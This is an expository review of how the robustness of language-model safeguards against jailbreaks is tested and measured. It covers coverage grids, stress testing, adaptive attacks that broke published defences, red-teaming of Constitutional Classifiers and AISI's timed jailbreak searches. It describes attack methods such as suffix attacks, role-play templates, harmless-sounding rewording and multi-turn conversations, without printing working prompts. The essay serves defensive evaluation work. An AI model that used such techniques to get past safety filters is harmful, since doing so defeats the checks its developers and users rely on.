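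Some newer coverage criteria don't define complete testing. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticise a leading one, NLC, which measures how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the extra tests reduce coverage. NLC's designers suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

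### ASTRAL: a grid of prompts

An outside tester can't see a commercial model's neurons but can divide prompts into categories. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) combines 14 categories of harm, six writing styles (such as slang, role-play and misspellings) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert) into a grid of 420 cells. GPT-3.5 wrote three prompts for each cell, 1,260 in total, and also judged the replies. The prompts were meant to resemble those of ordinary users rather than skilled attackers.

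Ugarte and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to fill the grid three times. For the first set, the model had examples of harmful requests to imitate. For the second, it also had examples of the styles and persuasion techniques, and for the third it could also search recent news. They compared these sets with 1,260 prompts drawn at random from an existing dataset, with the same number from each category of harm.

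On five of the seven models tested, at least two of the three ASTRAL sets more than doubled the number of unsafe replies. On the other two, Llama 3 and Vicuna, the best set produced 22% and 31% more. Across all seven models, the most successful set produced 1,126 unsafe replies out of 8,820, or about 13%.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from coverage, because GPT-3.5 imitated harmful requests that had already produced unsafe replies in earlier tests, and the random prompts did not have this advantage. Li and colleagues had raised the same problem with neuron coverage, where the search for errors could explain the results even if the coverage criterion contributed nothing. A fairer comparison would give GPT-3.5 the same examples and have it write 1,260 prompts without the grid.

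### RACC: coverage inside the model

Developers can inspect the internal activity of their own models, and this activity does seem relevant to jailbreaks. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, found that jailbreak prompts and normal prompts activate noticeably different neurons. But several older coverage criteria were impractical to use on language models. Storing the hidden states (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) for 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes.

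Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, reduce the amount of data by keeping only what seems related to safety. Their method has four steps:

1. Run 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set, through the model and record the hidden states in its middle layers.
2. Find the 64 directions in which these hidden states vary most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis.
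3. Measure how far each test prompt's hidden state lies along each direction.
4. Calculate six coverage scores from these measurements.

In step 3, the activation of direction j by prompt x is

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of the calibration set and v_j is the direction. The simplest score is the share of directions that at least one test prompt activates above a threshold. Another counts pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together, much like 2-way testing. In one model, some of the directions had recognisable subjects, such as weapons or self-harm.

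Under a good criterion, rephrased or harmless prompts should add little coverage, and prompts that succeed as jailbreaks should add more. Wei and colleagues tested this by adding different kinds of prompt to a basic set of harmful requests. The table shows the average increase in coverage across three small open models, with each cell giving results for two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench.

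| Prompts added | Increase in RACC | Increase in neuron coverage criteria |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8%, 11.0% | 8.8%, 7.9% |
| Rephrased versions of the same requests | 1.7%, 6.7% | 7.8%, 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8%, 2.7% | 21.6%, 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7%, 17.9% | 9.6%, 12.9% |

RACC is clearly less sensitive to harmless prompts than the older criteria are, but the evidence that it responds more strongly to successful jailbreaks is weaker. When Wei and colleagues varied the settings on Vicuna, they wrote that jailbreaks consistently raised the individual scores more than extra harmful requests did, but their tables mostly show the opposite. At the default settings, on both collections, the extra harmful requests raised five of the six scores more than the jailbreaks did.

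The coverage percentage also means little. In one test on Vicuna, the same prompts covered 72%, 52% or 20% of the directions, depending on the threshold. On Qwen 2.5, the basic ORBench set already scored about 100% on two of the six criteria, so adding successful jailbreaks couldn't raise those scores. A developer who used either score to decide when to stop testing would have stopped before trying those jailbreaks.

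RACC's results depend on its calibration set too. Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories of harm at a time, then measured test sets of equal size that also covered two categories. The combined score was 10% lower when only one category matched the calibration, and 25% lower when neither did. They see this as a strength, because the score reflects the harms the tester chose. But prompts about a harm the tester forgot would also score low, so a tester guided by the score might leave them out.

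An outside tester who sees only a model's replies can't use RACC. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on much larger ones.

### Can testers list the cells in advance?

An engineer can usually list a device's settings because someone designed them, but there is no such list for prompts. ASTRAL's grid, for example, has no dimension for language, so a model could pass every cell in English and still fail in Zulu, a language in which attacks worked well against GPT-4.

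Ugarte and colleagues suggest adding languages, and ten languages would increase the number of cells from 420 to 4,200. That would deal with known languages, but an attacker can also invent a new cipher and explain it in the prompt, and testers can't include a cipher that doesn't exist yet. They could add a cell for "other encodings", but they would learn little about the rest from testing a few examples.

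The list also has to grow as models improve. Stronger models can decode more ciphers, so a cipher that was harmless last year may work against a model's successor.

### Do prompts in one cell behave alike?

ASTRAL's own results suggest that they often don't. Its second and third sets of prompts had identical coverage, with three prompts for each of the 420 cells. On Llama 2, the second set produced 21 unsafe replies, while the third, which drew on recent news, produced 54.

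Some of those replies may have been safe, because the judge wrongly flagged 2.4% of safe replies in a separate check. That rate would mean about 30 false alarms in 1,260 replies. The exact counts for Llama 2 are therefore unreliable, but Ugarte and colleagues used the same judge for both sets, so its errors don't obviously explain the increase.

Random misspellings are a clearer counterexample. All misspelled versions of a request that use the same persuasion technique would fall in a single ASTRAL cell, yet Hughes and colleagues showed that some of these versions succeed and others fail.

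Because the model samples its replies, the same prompt can get a safe reply once and an unsafe one the next time. ASTRAL sent each prompt only once to save money. If three independent prompts from a cell all get safe replies, the 95% upper bound on the cell's failure rate is still 63%. (The rule of three is too rough for only three trials.)

Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 prompts per cell, or 126,000 for the whole grid. The tester would need about 900 per cell, or nearly 380,000 in total, for 95% confidence that all 420 bounds hold at once. An attacker can concentrate on the weakest cell, so a good average across the grid offers little protection.

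These bounds would come from random sampling within each cell of the grid, which only determines where to sample. They would depend on all the usual conditions for random sampling, including that the system stays fixed.

### How many factors does a jailbreak need?

Some jailbreaks need only one factor. The role-play template that worked on almost every question for GPT-3.5 is an example, and testing one technique at a time would have found it. Jailbreaking more robust models probably takes more complicated combinations of factors, but there seems to be no collection of jailbreaks like NIST's failure reports that would show how many factors are usually enough.

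FAR.AI's 67 techniques can be used to estimate roughly how many tests it would take to cover combinations. The table starts with the number of ways to choose two, three or four techniques, then multiplies that by FAR.AI's 360 harmful requests, by ten repeats to allow for randomness in the replies, and by 12 monthly versions of the model.

| | Pairs | Triples | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of techniques | 2,211 | 47,905 | 766,480 |
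| With 360 requests | 795,960 | 17.2 million | 276 million |
| With 10 repeats | 8.0 million | 172 million | 2.8 billion |
| With 12 versions | 95.5 million | 2.1 billion | 33.1 billion |

Some of these combinations are impossible, because each attack uses one core strategy and at most one format change and one follow-up message. If the other techniques can be combined freely, 1,807 of the 2,211 pairs remain possible. A single attack that uses six techniques also covers 15 pairs, 20 triples and 15 quadruples, so in theory the tester could use far fewer prompts.

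In practice, combining many techniques in one prompt may hide a jailbreak. Combinatorial testing saves so much work because a faulty pair of settings usually causes a failure whatever the other settings are. But a jailbreak that works with two techniques may fail when the tester adds a third, because the third makes the model more likely to refuse. The same role-play template made Llama 3 refuse questions it answered when asked plainly. A prompt combining the template with five other techniques would probably have shown only that the template didn't work.

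Conversations are also hard to cover. Kuhn and colleagues warn that combinatorial testing may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events, such as the messages in a multi-turn attack. If a tester sorted messages into 20 kinds, there would be about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten messages. The tester also can't choose the model's replies, which shape the rest of the conversation, so nobody can write the full test of an attack like Crescendo in advance. Covering only single prompts is a poor substitute, as Cisco's comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks showed.

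### What coverage is good for

Measuring coverage can still show testers what they have missed. Ugarte and colleagues note that one safety dataset mentioned fentanyl only once in 839 entries about drugs, although it is the leading cause of drug-related deaths. A grid with a row for each major drug would have exposed this gap, which a tester who saw only the total could have missed.

Coverage can also help testers avoid running near-duplicates. Wei and colleagues mixed useful test prompts with an equal number of rephrased and harmless ones, then used coverage to choose which to run first. On SorryBench, about 70% of the prompts that RACC's combined score put in the first half were useful, compared with 25% for the older neuron criteria. This could save a developer a lot of money even if RACC's percentages don't measure the remaining risk.

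A fixed grid also helps catch regressions, which are failures that an update introduces or brings back. A developer can run the same prompts on the old and new versions and look for cells that got worse, even if the average improved. Each prompt needs several runs, or random differences between replies will look like regressions. The developer should also keep some prompts out of training.

Coverage testing also makes comparisons between models fairer. If one company tests mostly fraud and another mostly weapons, their overall failure rates are a poor guide to which model is safer. Giving both models the same number of prompts in every cell removes that difference, and publishing the results for each cell lets customers focus on the harms that matter most to them.

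## Can stress scenarios stand in for the worst case?

A coverage grid spreads tests evenly, so most of them go to prompts unlikely to cause serious trouble. Stress testing concentrates instead on a few severe but plausible cases. If a system survives those, the tester infers that it would also survive anything milder. Banks and makers of automated vehicles use this method, which saves much testing when the inference is sound.

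### Recessions and sudden lane changes

Each year the US Federal Reserve invents a recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose in it. In the 2024 scenario, unemployment reached 10%, house prices fell 36% and commercial property prices fell 40%. The Fed then checks whether each bank's capital, which absorbs losses, would stay above the required minimum. A bank that could survive this recession could presumably survive a similar one in which unemployment reached only 7%.

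For automated vehicles, the scenario might be another car cutting in. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the vehicle to avoid a collision if the time to impact is more than

v/12 + 0.35 seconds

when the other car enters the lane, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to impact at which braking at 6 metres per second squared just prevents a crash, and the second allows for a short delay. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. A vehicle that copes with a 12-metre gap should also cope with a 20-metre one.

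These inferences depend on four assumptions, which are much less plausible for prompt attacks.

| Assumption | Banks and vehicles | An attacker who chooses the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases can be ranked by severity | Often, if only one or two quantities change | No common scale; the hardest prompt for one model may be easy for another |
| Experts can foresee the bad cases | Past recessions and crashes are a guide | Attackers invent techniques after the test |
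| Passing a hard case implies passing easier ones | Usually, for the same kind of shock | A model may refuse an obvious attack but answer a mild rewording |
| The hazard ignores the test plan | Recessions don't look for gaps in the scenarios | Attackers study the defence and look for gaps |

The assumptions behind a stress scenario can fail even without an attacker. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's severe scenarios at the time assumed that interest rates would fall, as they usually do in a recession. The bank was not yet due to take the test, but passing it would have shown little about this weakness. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from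 a crosswalk.

For language models, the third assumption fails even when testers compare whole categories of harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) stress-tests the safeguards of leading AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes one model for which AISI's experts needed five hours to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, but only ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. The developer had presumably put most of its effort into the gravest danger. A tester who checked only biology and assumed that lesser harms were at least as well protected against would have greatly overestimated the model's other safeguards.

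The same thing can happen with individual prompts. The detective-novel chatbot might refuse a user who poses as the author's lawyer and demands the ending, but tell someone choosing a fancy-dress costume which character ends up in prison.

Testers can at least rank attackers by their resources. An attacker can always ignore extra information or attempts, so having more of either never weakens the best available attack. For example, a system that resisted every possible attacker who knew its design would also resist every attacker who didn't. It therefore makes more sense to test against a well-resourced attacker than a severe prompt, which is roughly what expert red-teaming does. However, a real red team is only a sample of the attackers with its level of access and may miss what another team would find.

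### Working back from the harm

Reverse stress testing means assuming that a failure has happened, then working out which combinations of events could have caused it. British regulators began to require it of banks after the 2008 financial crisis. The method helps with the second assumption, because a bank doesn't have to begin with a list of scenarios that somebody already finds plausible.

The publisher of the detective novel could start with the murderer's name appearing in a newspaper and work back to how the reporter got it. The reporter might have extracted it from the chatbot directly, asked for it in another language, or eliminated the other suspects one by one. Working back also shows that in each of these routes the chatbot has access to the last chapter. Removing that chapter would block many routes, including some the publisher hadn't thought of, although the chatbot might still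 guess the murderer from earlier clues.

Developers can sometimes do something similar by removing dangerous material from a model's training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. This approach is harder to apply to cybersecurity, where the same knowledge helps people find and repair flaws.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also works back from severe harm, which it describes as needing a chain of successful steps. OpenAI puts safeguards at several points along the chain, so that an attacker who completes one step may still fail at the next.

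*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model of such a chain. In the model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a scientific process and otherwise gets partial information. If the process has ten steps and the attacker needs a detailed answer at every one, the chance of success is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

That figure holds only if the steps are independent. If one technique either works on all ten or fails on all ten, the chance stays at 60%, which is a hundred times higher. This is why universal jailbreaks are dangerous. Sharma and colleagues present their model as an illustration rather than an estimate, and it leaves out attackers who retry a failed step or take it to another company's model.

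Reverse stress testing is therefore a good way to decide what to protect, but it can't show that the analyst has found every route to the harm unless every route passes through something the developer can remove.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

The fourth assumption, that the hazard does not respond to the test plan, has been checked most thoroughly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of attacks or general-purpose search programs that were not adapted to the defence.

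The 12 defences worked in four ways. Some added protective instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some used a separate filter, and some ran a check that an attacker supposedly wouldn't know about. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed. Their three automated methods used gradients, reinforcement learning and a search that repeatedly modified the best prompts so far. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

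Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time, including PromptGuard, the filter that had completely stopped one template-based jailbreak in earlier tests. One defence had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark, but the adaptive search reached 96% on the same benchmark. Even the most resistant filter let through 71% of attacks.

The search beat one of the hidden checks 76% of the time without any information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design. Keeping the design secret helped a little, but it wouldn't have made this defence safe.

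On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them tried and a scenario counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. But it shows that an automated search can miss attacks that people find.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and gave some methods information an ordinary user wouldn't have, such as a filter's confidence score. They also tested mainly individual defences, whereas a commercial system usually combines several. Their results are therefore a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed against a product like ChatGPT, but much better evidence that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test barely predicts how a defence will perform against an attacker who can respond to it.

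### 3,000 hours against Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented test of a commercial-style safeguard against human attackers is Anthropic's test of Constitutional Classifiers. These filters are trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's reply as it is being written and can stop it partway through.

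Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They included academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. Each tried to get answers to the same ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give. The participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could submit a second attempt after learning which answers had passed.

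No submission answered all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the best participant's combined submissions answered only six. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, based on usage logs and their own reports, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The widely quoted figure of 3,000 hours is near the low end of this estimate.

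If the 183 participants were a random sample of similar attackers, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 1.6%, or 16 in 1,000, on the share who could find a universal jailbreak under the same conditions. The bound would not apply to more skilled attackers or those with more time. The participants also had little reason to keep improving an answer once it had earned the money.

The successful answers are also evidence against ranking prompts by severity. None of the successes used well-known universal jailbreaks that stated a harmful aim openly. The most successful participants reworded questions to sound harmless, or made the model write long replies likely to include some of the details the grader checked for. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these participants had mostly beaten the grading rather than the safeguards, and that many of the answers were much less useful than their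 scores suggested.

The test exposed a programming error that nobody had planned to look for and that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and one participant's apparent universal jailbreak depended on it.

Anthropic could not have sold the system it tested, because the classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The researchers later built a version that wrongly refused about 1.7% and blocked more of a sample of the participants' prompts than the old version did. But the participants had written those prompts to beat the old version, so replaying them against the new one was a fixed test, with the same weakness as the fixed tests that Nasr and colleagues criticise.

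In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration of the classifiers with eight levels to pass. The Decoder reports that someone passed all eight within six days, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent around 3,700 hours in total. No single technique had worked on every level by then, but Anthropic had accepted one as universal by the time the demonstration ended. This test and the earlier one had different rules and questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the demonstration showed within weeks that the earlier result didn't rule out universal jailbreaks.

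Anthropic has since developed classifiers that need much less compute to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a version that refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives. These results largely answer the objection that only an unusable system could pass such a test. They don't rule out a new kind of attack, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI announced in February 2026.

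### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, so it compares systems by how long its experts take to break them.

AISI's best-known comparison is between two leading models released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. For the first, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack, which got the model to comply with 98% of requests. The second took more than seven hours and required a new, more complicated attack, which worked on 89% of requests. AISI describes this as a fortyfold increase in effort and expects a novice would take far longer.

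Progress in making models harder to break has been uneven. Safeguards against biological misuse took about 30 minutes to break in one recent model and about five hours in another company's. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Across the models in a public contest on agent security, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the improvements mainly to companies' work on defences, such as extra classifiers. If so, developers can't count on their models becoming more robust just because they become more intelligent.

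### The tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.5 system card that AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final setup worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

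OpenAI also says the final setup blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testers. This shows that OpenAI had fixed those attacks, but not how long the same testers would have needed to find new ones.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI put far more effort into searching for universal jailbreaks itself. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in units of an older Nvidia chip called the A100. A thousand of these chips would need about a month to do that much work. The company then tried its best attack on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with these results:

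| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No attack | 83.6% |
| With the attack, blocking turned off | 83.0% |
| With the attack, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| With the attack, improved safeguards | 0% |

The jailbreak tax, the ability a model loses under an attack, was almost zero. The fall from 10% to 0% shows that OpenAI fixed the best attack its search had found, but it doesn't measure how well a new attack would work. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

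AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds while OpenAI made repairs. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked over long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and seemed to preserve the model's abilities. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

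AISI's blog lists no separate account of these tests, so the public evidence comes from OpenAI. The company had little reason to exaggerate its failures, but it could have left out details that would help outsiders judge how serious they were. For example, the system card omits how many rounds there were and whether each took longer than the one before. If the times were rising steeply, the repairs were probably making new jailbreaks scarcer.

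The result suggests that an automated search using 700,000 hours of computing did not remove the need for outside experts. It does not show that a few hours of human work was more effective than the search, because AISI may have used automated tools of its own and knew things about the safeguards that an ordinary attacker would not.

### Why did FAR.AI find nothing?

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, days after its launch. Differences between the tests explain the apparent conflict between the two results.

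| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and live classifier verdicts | The public API |
| Attacks | Developed over repeated rounds with feedback | 1,500 attacks fixed in advance |
| Domains with published results | Cyber | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosives |
| Setting | Included long tasks with the model as an agent | Chat, with scripted follow-up messages at most |
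| Version | Versions under repair before launch | The version released in July |
| Universal jailbreaks | Some in every round | None |

Both tests covered cyber misuse, so the domain can't explain the difference. The version might explain part of it, because by the time FAR.AI began testing, OpenAI had already worked on the jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI's access must have helped too, since an attacker who can read a monitor's reasoning can see why an attempt failed, while FAR.AI saw only what any customer would.

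Adaptivity probably mattered a great deal, since FAR.AI had left out adaptive attacks. But nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. A useful experiment would give the AISI team only the public API to the released model and measure how long the team took.

In a second example, Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, although AISI had taken only six hours to find one in an earlier configuration. A search through common attacks can evidently find none in a system much like one that experts recently broke.

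The AISI result doesn't prove that an outsider could have broken the released GPT-5.6 within hours, because AISI had extra access. That access made its test more severe than FAR.AI's, so failing it is less damning, though passing it would have been more reassuring. A developer deciding whether to rely on its safeguards against a well-resourced attacker should still give AISI's result more weight, because such an attacker would adapt and might learn a lot about the safeguards from their behaviour.

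The name GPT-5.6 Sol now also refers to more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updates released on August 6, distinguishes a July version, still used in the coding tool Codex, from a newer August version in ChatGPT. FAR.AI's July test did not cover the August version.

### What do hours measure?

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies calls the time his AISI team takes to break a model "a pretty rough metric". It is easy to understand and reflects the effort a real attack requires better than a success rate on a list of prompts does, but it depends on the testers as well as the system.

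In the first Constitutional Classifiers test, 183 people found no universal jailbreak in roughly 4,700 hours. Assuming a constant average rate of discovery, the rule of three implies an average of at least 1,600 hours per jailbreak. AISI's specialists usually report taking minutes or hours. They tested different systems against different success criteria, but they are also professionals who bring attacks and tools from earlier tests. Davies says his team also found several attacks when it worked with Anthropic on the same kind of classifier.

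Testers also improve. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated methods. If a model released in 2026 takes as long to break as one from 2025, the newer model may be stronger, because it faced better attackers. The times are easiest to compare when the same people test both systems with the same tools and access.

Testers also usually stop timing at the first success. A time of six hours might mean that the system had one obscure weakness and the testers were lucky, or that it had hundreds that each took about six hours to find. Repairing the weakness they found would make the system safe in the first case but achieve little in the second.

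Even the average time is uncertain after a single search. If testers find jailbreaks at random but at a constant average rate, one search that takes six hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average from about 1.6 to 237 hours. Under the same assumption, AISI's comparison of ten minutes with seven hours gives an interval for the improvement from about 1.1-fold to more than 1,600-fold. The evidence for some improvement is stronger than this calculation suggests, because a publicly known attack broke the first model and the second needed a new one, but the "fortyfold" figure is much less certain.

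Finding a jailbreak can also take much longer than using it. The ten-minute result was quick because someone else had already done the work and published it. If an expert spends seven hours finding a technique and then posts it online, others may be able to use it in a few minutes, at least until the developer blocks it.

A more informative test would continue after the first success. The developer would patch each jailbreak, the same testers would start again, and the published results would include every search time, even those of testers who gave up. If the times rose from 6 hours to 60 and then 600, the developer would have some evidence that the easy jailbreaks were running out.

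## What do formal certificates guarantee?

A certificate is a mathematical or statistical guarantee that, unlike the tests described so far, also covers inputs nobody has tried. It specifies a set or distribution of inputs, a property of the system's replies, and a level of confidence. The publisher of the detective novel might certify, with 95% confidence, that a random message generated by a particular program has less than a 1% chance of getting the chatbot to name the murderer in its reply.

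The first part matters most for security because the guarantee does not cover messages from any other source. Certificates for image classifiers can cover every image within a small distance of an original, but prompts have no natural distance limit, so each method has to choose its own set of inputs.

A guarantee about randomly generated prompts can offer little protection against any particular attack, even if the generator could produce every attack. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) certify how often a model's replies are free of bias when random text precedes the prompt. One of their generators picks each token uniformly from the whole vocabulary, so it could produce any jailbreak of the right length, including undiscovered ones. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a text of 20 tokens, it would produce a given jailbreak about once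 in 10^100 attempts, while an attacker who knows the jailbreak can send it every time. Chaudhary and colleagues describe their guarantees as covering average behaviour, not the worst case.

### Voting among altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, built a defence around a weakness of attacks like GCG, which add a suffix of odd-looking characters to a forbidden request. These suffixes are fragile. Replacing a tenth of their characters at random could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM uses this in three steps:

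1. Make N copies of the incoming prompt and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. Send every copy to the model and have a judge mark each reply as safe or unsafe.
3. Take a majority vote, with ties counting as safe, and return one of the replies that agrees with the result.

The defence can be applied without knowing where the suffix is, or whether there is one. It needs N replies for every prompt, and the altered text makes the model less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

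The certificate assumes that the attack suffix is what Robey and colleagues call k-unstable, meaning that it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. The chance that the vote returns a safe reply can then be calculated from how often random changes alter at least k of the suffix's characters.

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) attacked two models with 7 billion parameters and found that success faded gradually as more characters of the suffix changed, then levelled off above zero. They therefore replaced the assumption that changing at least k characters always stops the attack with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the chance of an unsafe reply is at most ε. Setting ε to zero gives the original assumption.

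Let s be the chance that a single altered copy gets a safe reply, and let X be the number of changes that land in the suffix. The new bound is

s ≥ (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k)

The bound assumes the worst about copies with fewer than k changes in the suffix, counting all of them as unsafe. The vote returns a safe reply if at least half of the N copies do, which has probability

sum over t from N/2 to N of C(N, t) × s^t × (1 − s)^(N − t)

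(If N is odd, the sum starts at the next whole number above N/2.)

Kumarappan and Mehrotra consider a company that wants at least a 95% chance of stopping GCG attacks on Llama 2. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24. In their measurements, six changes to the suffix were enough to bring the attack's success rate below 5%, so they set k = 6 and ε = 0.05. On average, ten of the 24 changes land in the suffix, and at least six land there 97.8% of the time. This makes s at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. They suggest ten copies, though by their formula two would exceed the 95% target.

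The guarantee depends heavily on k. These figures apply the formula to the same prompt, with ten copies and ε still at 0.05.

| Changes needed to break the suffix (k) | One copy is safe, at least | The vote returns a safe reply, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92.9% | 99.998% |
| 8 | 82.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 55.3% | 75% |
| 12 | 24.2% | 7% |

If an attacker found a suffix that tolerated twice as many changes, the company would have almost no guarantee. The mathematics does not rule out such a suffix, because k is a property of the attacker's suffix, and the company can measure k only on attacks it already has.

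Another problem is that Kumarappan and Mehrotra define ε for each suffix separately but take their 5% estimate from a success rate averaged over many prompts. The average would still be 5% if 5% of suffixes worked after any number of changes and the other 95% never did. For the durable suffixes, every copy would get an unsafe reply and the vote would fail every time. An attacker who tested suffixes on the defended system would soon keep only the durable ones.

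Even if the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only one attempt. A 99.998% chance of a safe reply still means about one failure in 48,000 attempts, and an attacker can send the same prompt again.

Attackers can also avoid suffixes. PAIR rewrites the whole request in ordinary language, which is much less sensitive to a few typing errors than a suffix is. SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but its original certificate doesn't cover PAIR. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher, so a company would need a larger k, a larger ε or more copies. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random character changes with rewordings that keep the prompt's meaning. This seems better suited to attacks like PAIR, but a proof based on the number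 of changed characters doesn't apply to paraphrases.

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, using GCG on a simplified version of the defence that allowed gradients, and found it no stronger than the ordinary attack. This is mildly reassuring, but Nasr and colleagues broke many defences that had passed their designers' own tests. The newer certificate is explicitly limited to attackers who cannot adapt the suffix to the altered copies.

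### Certifying conversations

To produce a statistical certificate, the tester specifies a random process for generating attacks, samples from it, and calculates a confidence interval for how often the attacks succeed. This method requires no assumptions about why attacks fail. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) extended it from single prompts to whole conversations.

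The researchers began with 68 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, 28 about chemical and biological threats and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, three language models wrote less harmful questions on related subjects, and the researchers kept 100. They then linked pairs of questions that were similar in meaning but not near-duplicates, forming a network in which a conversation can move from one question to a related one.

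For the murderer's name, the network might link a question about the victim's will to one about the victim's relatives, and that to one about who was in the house. The conversation moves through the network as a Markov process, which means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. Here the state is the current question plus the set of questions already used, so that no question repeats. Wang and colleagues defined four ways to choose the questions:

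- at random from all 100, with a 20% chance of putting a known jailbreak text before each one
- along a path of linked questions
- along a path that must end on a question close to the harmful request
- adaptively, where the next question is more likely to be closer to the harmful request after an answer and further from it after a refusal

For each request, model and method, they sampled 50 conversations. GPT-4o judged whether any reply in a conversation gave the harmful information. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, turned the count into a 95% interval. If none of the 50 conversations succeeds, the interval runs from 0 to 7.1%. (The rule of three gives 6%, because it puts all of the 5% error on one side.)

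The table shows the median lower and upper bounds across the cybercrime requests for two of the four methods.

| Model | Random, some with a jailbreak text | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

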